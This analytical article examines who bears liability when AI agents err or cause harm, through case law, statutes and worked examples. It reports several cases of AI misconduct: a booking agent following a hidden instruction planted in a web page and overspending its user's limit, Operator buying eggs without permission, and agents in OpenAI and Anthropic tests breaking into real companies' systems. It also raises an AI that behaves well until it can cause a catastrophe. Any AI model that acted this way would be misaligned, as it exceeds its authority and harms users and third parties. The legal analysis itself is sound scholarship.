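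Haykel worries that companies will use these rules against ordinary users. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission, despite safeguards that should have made it ask first. But Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, and a company could argue that this made him partly responsible.

### What each precaution is worth

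Lawyers and economists often want to put liability on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, which they call the least-cost avoider. An invented calculation shows how this works. Suppose one booking in 1,000 goes wrong in the way Dana's did and costs the customer $1,500. The expected loss is $1,500 ÷ 1,000, or $1.50 per booking. Each party can take one precaution:

- Norvane can train its model to resist hidden instructions. This costs $0.40 per booking and removes 60% of the risk, which saves $0.90.
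- Tessel can make the customer confirm the price before the agent pays. This costs $0.20 and removes 80% of the risk, which saves $1.20.
- Dana can check the hotel, the price and the terms herself. This takes time worth $2.00 and removes 90% of the risk, which saves $1.35.

Norvane's and Tessel's precautions each save more than they cost when taken alone. Dana's checking prevents the most harm, but she would spend $2.00 to save $1.35. She would also lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

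Norvane's fix is no longer worth its cost once Tessel adds its confirmation step, which reduces the expected loss to $0.30. If the two reductions are independent, the fix removes 60% of that, so Norvane would spend $0.40 to save $0.18. Tessel's step is worth adding even if Norvane acts first, because it costs $0.20 and removes $0.48 of the remaining $0.60.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected loss | Total per booking |
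|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Norvane | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| Tessel | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| Dana | $2.00 | $0.15 | $2.15 |
| Norvane and Tessel | $0.60 | $0.12 | $0.72 |

The result holds even without independence, because only $0.30 of expected loss remains after Tessel acts, and a $0.40 fix would cost more than that even if it caught every remaining failure. It does depend on the other figures. If customers get used to clicking "confirm" without reading, and Tessel's step prevents only 40% of losses, $0.90 remains and Norvane's fix saves $0.54, more than its $0.40 cost. The fix could also cost less per booking. If it is a one-time expense of $400,000, it costs $0.40 per booking over a million bookings but $0.10 over four million. A developer whose model serves many deployers may therefore have good reason to act even when each deployer has its own safeguards.

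The liability rule affects who acts to prevent losses. If customers bear their own losses, Tessel has no direct financial reason to spend $0.20 on the confirmation step, and nobody acts. Under strict liability, Tessel would add the step and pay the remaining $0.30 in losses. Under negligence, Tessel would also add it, because a court would find it careless to omit such a cheap precaution, but customers would bear the $0.30. If Norvane alone were strictly liable, it would choose its own fix, at a total cost of $1.00, unless it could pay Tessel to add the confirmation step.

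Dividing liability too unevenly also weakens the incentive to take precautions. If Tessel had to pay only 10% of each loss, its step would cost it $0.20 and save it only $0.12. The same thing happens if Tessel is liable for everything but only one victim in ten can prove a case. A company may skip further safety work when it expects claims to cost less than the precautions, according to an article in Lawfare. Poor logs can therefore remove the incentive by making cases harder to prove.

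### Dividing duties by role

A calculation like this needs figures that courts rarely have. Governments and companies can instead publish lists of what each party should do.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2023, was an early attempt to divide responsibility among the model developer, the system deployer and the user. One company can have two of these roles, as OpenAI later did with Operator. The paper proposed practices such as checking that an agent suits its task, requiring a person's approval for some actions, and making sure someone can always shut the agent down. Kolt quotes its principle that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. This would guarantee Dana someone to claim from, but it doesn't determine which company.

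Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, focuses on organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent. It also advises them to assign duties to their own managers, engineers and security staff, and to set outside suppliers' duties by contract. The framework says users should learn what the agent can do and what remains their own responsibility. Under this framework, limiting the agent's payments would clearly be Tessel's job.

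The framework is voluntary and doesn't determine who compensates a victim. But Haykel notes that courts struggle to judge reasonable care in AI because they lack clear standards, and a published list gives them something to compare a company's conduct with.

Companies can also divide the cost by contract. Gabison and Xian recommend this because a developer can't anticipate everything its customers will do with an agent. But they think lawmakers and courts must first clarify who is liable when there is no contract. Norvane and Tessel can bargain over such a clause, but Dana can only accept Tessel's terms or go elsewhere, and a third party has no contract with either company.

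### Should the rules for software be stricter than those for people?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, and a company could try to escape them by pointing out that its program has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care.

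Ayres and Balkin's approach would raise the duty of care in some areas. A US public figure who sues a human author for defamation must show that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a language model invented the statement, Ayres and Balkin would hold its designers liable for carelessness alone. They argue that the law excuses some human mistakes so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop people from speaking, and that current programs have no freedom of speech to protect. They also expect users to take care, for example by checking a model's answer about another person's crimes before publishing it.

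Under this principle, if Tessel would have to repay Dana after a human employee spent $2,400 against her instructions, it should have to repay her when its software does the same. Tessel couldn't excuse the agent by saying that the hidden passage would have deceived anyone, because a human employee would not have seen it.

Herbosch agrees that familiar legal ideas can handle agents. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is, but he finds current law too lenient on developers. Ideally, he would make developers strictly liable for most harm and give deployers a duty of reasonable care that increases with their knowledge of the agent's limits. If Norvane had clearly warned Tessel about hidden instructions, Tessel would bear more of Dana's loss, which would give developers a reason to warn deployers. Courts would have to consider what a deployer should have known, or deployers might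 avoid reading the warnings. Herbosch suggests moving toward strict liability by treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect.

Herbosch makes an exception for agents that benefit people who don't pay for them. A self-driving car, for example, protects cyclists by avoiding accidents, but its maker can't charge them for it. If the maker had to pay for every accident that still happened, it might build fewer cars than society wants, so he suggests spreading part of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. The exception hardly applies to hotel bookings, where the customer gets most of the benefit.

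Product liability would focus on the developer. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers it one of the most promising approaches to AI harm because it focuses on product defects. A court then has to decide how safe a product should be. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, would ask whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect perfection, so a developer wouldn't automatically be liable when a safeguard sometimes fails. Without this limit, a developer could face more liability for adding an imperfect safeguard than for adding none. But companies could also use warnings to lower expectations, and Ayres and Balkin insist that a warning does not excuse a careless design.

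Product liability may also fail to cover harm from agents that a company never sold. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment and open-source release among its limits. The attack on Hugging Face would be a test case for the first limit, because it came from agents that OpenAI was running internally.

Weil wants courts to go further and treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The developer would then pay for foreseeable harm arising from that danger even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Weil argues that reasonable precautions aren't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use can't eliminate the risk. Weil answers the objection that strict liability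 would slow innovation by arguing that it would do so only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when developers ought to slow down.

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harm but acknowledges its appeal, since it is hard to say how a self-driving car could be negligent, or how a victim could prove a defect in a neural network with billions of numbers. Weil's analogy also fits Dana's case poorly, because spending too much on a hotel room is an ordinary commercial mistake without the danger that justifies strict liability for dynamite.

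The rule could instead depend on what the agent does. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argued that a single rule for all AI, including one that treated all AI as a product, would usually be unworkable. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting. Under Logue's proposal for finance and law in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, an AI adviser would be strictly liable for failing to carry out a task correctly, but it wouldn't have to insure clients against a falling market. By analogy, Tessel would repay Dana for exceeding her limit but not for choosing a hotel she found dull. This seems the best fit for her case, because a price limit is easy to check and Tessel can enforce it cheaply.

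### Could the agent itself be liable?

A few scholars have considered making agents directly liable under certain conditions. In 2026 President Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

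A law could deal with the first objection by requiring each agent's company to hold money. Suppose Tessel moved its booking agent into a separate company with $10,000. That would repay six customers like Dana in full and leave the seventh $500 short. Tessel would keep its past profits and could set up another company. Victims would be better off than if they had to sue a program with no assets, but worse off than if they could sue Tessel.

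Herbosch also notes that an agent would need a human representative, which complicates the proposal. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has treated corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as legal persons, but always through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents.

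*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes keeping the useful parts of legal personhood without granting it to AI agents. Courts would decide when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to someone. Dana could then rely on what the agent did without suing the agent.

### Harm too large to pay for

Even a large company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a new kind of hidden passage affects 100,000 of Tessel's bookings in one weekend and each customer loses $1,500. The losses total $150 million. If Tessel has only $10 million, customers can recover at most $100 each on average.

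Tessel also has too little incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a weekend, and a $1 million safeguard would rule it out. The safeguard is worth buying because it would prevent an expected loss of $3 million. But Tessel can lose no more than $10 million, so the safeguard would save it only $200,000 in expected losses, and a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

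Weil is mainly concerned with far worse disasters, such as an AI system killing a million people. No company could pay the victims, and a big enough catastrophe might leave no court to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes making companies pay before such a disaster happens, through punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The drug company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a similar system could have caused a catastrophe.

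This works only if small disasters, or near misses, are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, Weil calculates, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest amount that a company can insure. With ten, they could cover only ten times that amount. An AI system that behaved well until it could do great damage would give courts no near misses to punish. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and Weil acknowledges that this requires better methods.

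Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation of frontier AI is in place. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because liability directly addresses the risk that developers impose on others. But he accepts that liability does little about harm with no obvious plaintiff, such as election interference. Liability also gives a company no reward for safety research that benefits everyone else.

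### Will insurers cover agents?

Insurance can pay victims when a company can't. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would require AI developers to carry insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme would help Dana, but it would give Tessel little reason to be more careful unless Tessel's contributions depended on its record.

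An insurer can create that incentive through its premiums. If Tessel makes a million bookings a year and is liable for every loss, an insurer should expect to pay $1.5 million without the confirmation step and $300,000 with it. The insurer could then cut Tessel's premium by up to $1.2 million for a step that costs $200,000. To offer the discount, the insurer has to check that the step exists and works, which gives it a reason to inspect agents that regulators may never look at.

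Some insurers have become less willing to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. A company that adds an agent to its website could therefore lose cover it assumed it had. Even without these exclusions, Tessel would need a different policy for losses like Dana's, because general liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation.

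Insurers usually rely on claims arriving separately, as house fires mostly do. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all agents depend on models from a few companies, so claims involving agents are more likely to arrive together. One flaw in Norvane's model could produce claims against hundreds of deployers in the same week.

Insurers have begun to offer specialist policies for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for companies facing claims over an AI tool that performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance to those that pass. Some insurers therefore seem to think they can price the risk, though they have little claims history to work from. Abraham and Sharkey treat the availability of insurance as one factor in deciding how much liability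 is reasonable. If lawmakers required cover that nobody would sell, small deployers such as Tessel would have to close, while companies rich enough to pay claims themselves could carry on if the law let them self-insure.

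## What does existing law say when an agent errs or does harm?

Lawmakers and courts had people or much simpler programs in mind when they developed most of the rules that now apply to AI agents. How well those rules work depends on what went wrong. An agent may buy something its user didn't want, a company's AI system may mislead or wrongly reject someone, or an agent may damage a stranger's property.

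### Is Dana bound by the booking?

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step, including both a simple checkout page and Tessel's agent. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Ohio's version, via Trellis). So Dana can't escape the contract merely because she never saw the price.

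The Quillon is in New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies there. Under E-SIGN, programs can form contracts as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which has to be determined under other law. Unlike UETA, E-SIGN has no rule for correcting errors.

Under section 10 of UETA, a customer who means to book one room but types 11 can cancel if the hotel's booking program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the hotel promptly, return anything they received, and not have benefited from it. The hotel can't remove this right through its terms of service.

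Dana made no such error, because she typed $900 and meant $900. An official comment published with Colorado's version, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*, limits the right to cases where an individual made the error. It treats an electronic agent's error as a "system error", which the general law of mistake usually governs.

Some summaries describe the right more broadly. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says individuals may avoid an agent's transactions if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, even one they made themselves. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) similarly describes a user's right to reverse a purchase. This reading would help Dana, since Tessel's agent never asked her to confirm the price. But the statute, as in Michigan Legislature's *Change or error in transmission of electronic record*, refers to "an error made by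 the individual", so the narrower reading is probably correct.

Under the general law of mistake, a US court may release one side from a contract if that side was wrong about something basic and the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Dana's position depends on who wrote the hidden passage. If the hotel's staff wrote it, they caused the mistake, and she could also accuse the hotel of fraud. If an intruder wrote it, the hotel received an ordinary booking at its own published rate, and a court would be more likely to hold her to the booking.

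Deciding what the other side knew is harder when that side was also using software. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in 2020 in Quoine v. B2C2. After a fault on an exchange, trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange had reversed the trades. Since software has no knowledge, the majority looked at what the seller's programmer had known. The programmer hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood. That software followed fixed rules, but a language model's developer may have no idea what prices it will offer, so the same test could almost always favor the company using the model.

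### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) published a newer set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide to how it should work. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. It isn't obvious whether that person is Dana or Tessel. The guide's factors include who benefits from the action, which points to Dana, and who deploys the system and controls its settings, which points to Tessel.

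The guide adds that someone may use a system on another person's behalf, and that the model law leaves agency law in place. If Tessel used the agent on Dana's behalf, Tessel would be in the position of a human travel agent who overspent. Dana would be bound only if the hotel could reasonably think Tessel had authority to spend $2,400. The hotel probably could, because nothing in the booking suggested otherwise.

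Article 8, which countries may leave out, would give Dana another argument. The hotel couldn't rely on the agent's action if she could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The guide applies this to errors that outsiders cause, so it would cover a hidden passage. Dana easily meets the first condition because she set a $900 limit. The second depends on what the hotel could see. If a signed payment mandate had come with the booking, the hotel would have known her limit. An identifier or mandate can change who bears a loss even if it doesn't stop the payment.

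### Was the payment unauthorized?

US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized credit card charges to $50. A charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A thief's purchases meet this definition, but Tessel's may not, because Dana gave it her card to pay for a hotel.

An Alabama court decided a similar case, Martin v. American Express, in 1978. Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 limit didn't apply, because Martin had handed over the card voluntarily. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow this decision, but under its reasoning Dana would owe the full $2,400.

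The federal rules for debit cards don't help Dana either. If a customer gives someone her card or login, that person's payments don't count as unauthorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Dana learned of the problem from her card statement, too late to tell the bank. US payment law therefore protects her much better against a stranger who steals her card number than against an agent that ignores her limit.

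A credit card customer can sometimes refuse to pay because of a dispute with the seller. This would help Dana if the hotel had planted the passage. But the right usually covers only purchases made in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of home, and that limit is hard to apply to online bookings.

EU payment law has a rule closer to her problem. A customer who approved a payment through a seller without specifying the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was higher than they could reasonably have expected. But a bank could argue that Tessel's agent did specify the amount, so the rule might not cover her either.

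Payment companies could promise more than the law requires. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, notes that Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership to build agents that shop for people. He asks whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases its customers didn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if it won't.

### A chatbot's promise: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may also have to pay when its AI system gives someone wrong information. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow refunds after travel.

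British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024 and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. The tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another.

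The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also presented little evidence about how the chatbot worked or what the company had done to make it accurate, so a better-prepared company might do better. The claim also requires that the customer relied on the misleading statement. If Tessel's agent had told Dana that a room was refundable and she had then approved the booking, Moffatt would be a useful example for her lawyer. But the agent sent its misleading message after the money had gone.

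Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them because, much as Ayres and Balkin argue, a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing people with software. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a similar failure by MyCity, New York City's chatbot for businesses. In answers that nobody at City Hall had written, it told owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment.

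### Job applications: Mobley v. Workday

Companies use Workday's software to sort and rank job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday's main defense is that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and Mobley alleges that employers gave Workday the task of rejecting candidates. Lin wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains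 that she wanted to avoid a loophole in liability, and that the federal agency that enforces these laws supported the theory. Under this theory, the agent is Workday, a company that can pay damages, and its software is still a tool.

Mobley also doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, because he can rely on disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. This suits claims about software, which has no motives. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. In June she had also kept claims under California law in the case.

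In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that they shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged people their age. More than 15,000 have joined.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want, which it says would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that the features scored the great majority of the 15,000. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled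 a feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

These are Workday's arguments, and no court has yet decided whether its software discriminated or whether it was the employers' agent. Visibility matters in such a case because applicants can't see whether an employer had switched on a feature, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages. If Lin breaks up the group, thousands of people may have to prove separately that software scored them, and few would find that worth the cost.

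### Google's AI summaries in Germany

On May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly responsible for the content of its AI search summaries. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for a scam to searches for a Munich publisher. When people ran that search, the summary began with "yes", followed by accusations that the publisher and a related company lured customers into subscriptions and changed names to avoid detection. Google's AI had confused them with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention them.

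The publishers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but a similar summary still appeared on February 10.

German law normally makes a search engine responsible for other people's web pages only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule should apply, since its summaries were based on other websites and users knew they should check AI answers. The court disagreed for several reasons:

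- The summary made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, in its own words and with its own structure.
- Google controls the AI and its algorithms, and can compare a summary with its sources.
- People need search results to use the internet, but they can manage without summaries.
- The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made, so they would otherwise have had little protection.

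The court issued a temporary order banning Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It didn't award damages. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop a violation without finding them at fault, so the ruling doesn't show what Google would owe a company that lost customers. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

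German courts don't all agree. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a common direction in decisions from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the issue on appeal from the Hamm case. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a June 1 decision in Berlin that went the other way. The court thought users understood the summaries as information from other websites and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, which may explain part of the difference.

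The Munich court's reasoning fits a company that controls both the AI and the service built on it. Tessel controls its booking service but rents Norvane's model, so it could argue that it has less influence over what the agent writes. But Tessel can check a message before sending it, and the court thought it important that Google could have checked.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Moffatt, Mobley and the publishers could all identify the company behind the system. Many victims who have never dealt with an agent's provider can do so too, but they also have to prove that the product was defective. The EU has revised its product liability law to make this easier. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones.

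Suppose an agent in Lisbon is tidying its user's shared online folder and deletes files that belong to two other people. Rui loses family photos, and Marta, a wedding photographer, loses pictures she took for clients.

The revised directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. Rui can therefore claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. He still has to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused him a loss. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. If a faulty model made the agent unsafe, the company that supplied the model can be liable along with the company that built the agent. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

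Rui probably has no access to the agent's logs or test results. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

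The court also presumes causation when the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. It can presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if Rui shows that they are likely. The company can rebut each presumption with evidence, which gives it another reason to keep good logs.

Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If someone had hidden an instruction in the folder and the agent had followed it because of a defect, the manufacturer would still owe Rui full compensation.

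Marta can't use the directive because it excludes data that people use for their work. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for business, and loss of non-work data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It wouldn't cover Dana's extra $1,500, Mobley's rejections or the publishers' damaged reputation. It applies mainly to manufacturers, so a business that carelessly uses a non-defective agent usually wouldn't be liable under it.

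In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of these losses. It would have helped people who sued over someone's fault, including for discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Marta therefore has to rely on Portuguese law, and a victim in another member state may face different rules on proof.

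### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company or person sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A victim still has to prove a case under an existing rule such as negligence, and defendants keep their other arguments. If Dana sued in California, Tessel could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the hidden passage, that its own conduct didn't cause the loss, or that Norvane was more to blame. AB 316 is most useful against a defendant whose only excuse is the agent's autonomy. UNCITRAL's article 10 has a similar effect for contracts, since using an automated system doesn't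 excuse a company from complying with the law.

### When an agent breaks in and nobody intended it

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did things for which a human hacker could go to prison. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, applies only to people and companies, and only if the access was intentional. The Act can apply to OpenAI as a company, but a company's intent comes from the people who work for it, and none of them is known to have decided to attack Hugging Face. Since the agents carried out the break-in, no single person or company clearly both committed the act and intended it.

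Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that hacking charges are unlikely, both for this incident and for the break-ins by Anthropic's models that came to light soon afterwards. In some of Anthropic's tests, the models were told that their environment was entirely simulated, but because of a configuration error it wasn't, and they broke into real companies' systems.

Some people have compared these incidents to the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers, and a court convicted him under the same law although he hadn't meant to do the damage. The appeals court held that the law required intent to access the computers, not intent to harm them. Morris had designed his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skills inside an environment it believed was closed.

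Criminal liability also depends on whether prosecutors bring charges, and a former litigator quoted in the coverage doubted that they would. Techdirt also relays a suggestion that prosecutors might be more willing if the agents had disrupted critical infrastructure or come from a Chinese company.

The gap is smaller for ordinary users. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon v. Perplexity, a person who deliberately sends an agent to break into a computer would have little defense. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the legal scholar Eric Goldman says he thinks courts will look more closely at how much providers help their users. He suggests that the provider becomes the one legally responsible at some undefined point.

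The law has good reason to require intent, since people shouldn't go to prison for accidents, but the requirement can reward ignorance. A company that monitors its agents less is less likely to know what they are doing, and so less likely to have criminal intent. Prosecutors would have had a much stronger case if OpenAI's staff had watched the attack and knowingly let it continue. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that agents are testing the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

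### Can ordinary negligence fill the gap?

A victim can sue even when nobody has committed a crime. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece from September 2026, argues that an agent's autonomy gives nobody immunity. Negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care, so Hugging Face wouldn't have to show that OpenAI wanted the break-in. It could ask whether the test environment was secure enough, and why OpenAI resumed testing after its agents had compromised one of its own systems.

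This argument is strong when an identifiable company ran the agent, but a negligence claim could still fail because of the type of loss. Much of Hugging Face's cost would have been staff time spent investigating the attack and replacing stolen credentials. Courts may treat this as purely financial loss, which negligence law often doesn't cover. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so a breach of contract claim might be easier if the terms of use forbade unauthorized access.

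Other writers doubt that existing law is enough. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

Farrar describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard try to separate easy cases from hard ones, using categories from medieval English law on animals. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and the owner is responsible for its mistakes. A high-risk system with an owner is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied is like a fox, tolerated but hard to control. A dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf,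 and existing law may not make anyone liable for the harm it does.

Farrar's article treats the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. For liability, however, those agents were closer to escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI had built them, was running them and eventually shut them down. Negligence law already applies to owners who fail to contain a dangerous animal. It is much less useful against an agent that pays for its own servers and whose creator nobody can find.

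### How contracts shift the loss

A contract often determines who pays before a court considers any of these rules. Tessel's terms of service might make customers responsible for every booking the agent makes, limit Tessel's liability to $100 and require disputes to go to private arbitration. If a court enforced those terms, Dana would recover at most $100 of her $1,500. If the terms also barred her from joining other customers' claims, pursuing that $100 alone would hardly be worth the effort. The terms might also require Dana to indemnify Tessel, meaning she would have to cover its losses if the hotel sued it over her booking.

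Courts don't enforce every such term. US judges can reject unconscionable (grossly unfair) terms, and EU law makes unfair terms in consumer contracts non-binding. Companies also can't use terms to remove the UETA right to undo a typing error, or limit what they owe an injured person under the EU's Product Liability Directive. But a US customer challenging a $100 limit usually has to pay a lawyer far more than that.

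Businesses use similar terms with each other. Suppose Tessel pays Norvane $100,000 a year and Norvane limits its liability to one year's fees. If there were 1,000 losses of $1,500, Tessel would have to pay at least $1.4 million, even if Norvane's model was entirely at fault. Tessel could ask for a higher limit, but a small deployer has little bargaining power against a major developer.

Standard contract terms might help smaller companies. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set prepared for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The terms cover only contracts between businesses, and the institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft when it was published.

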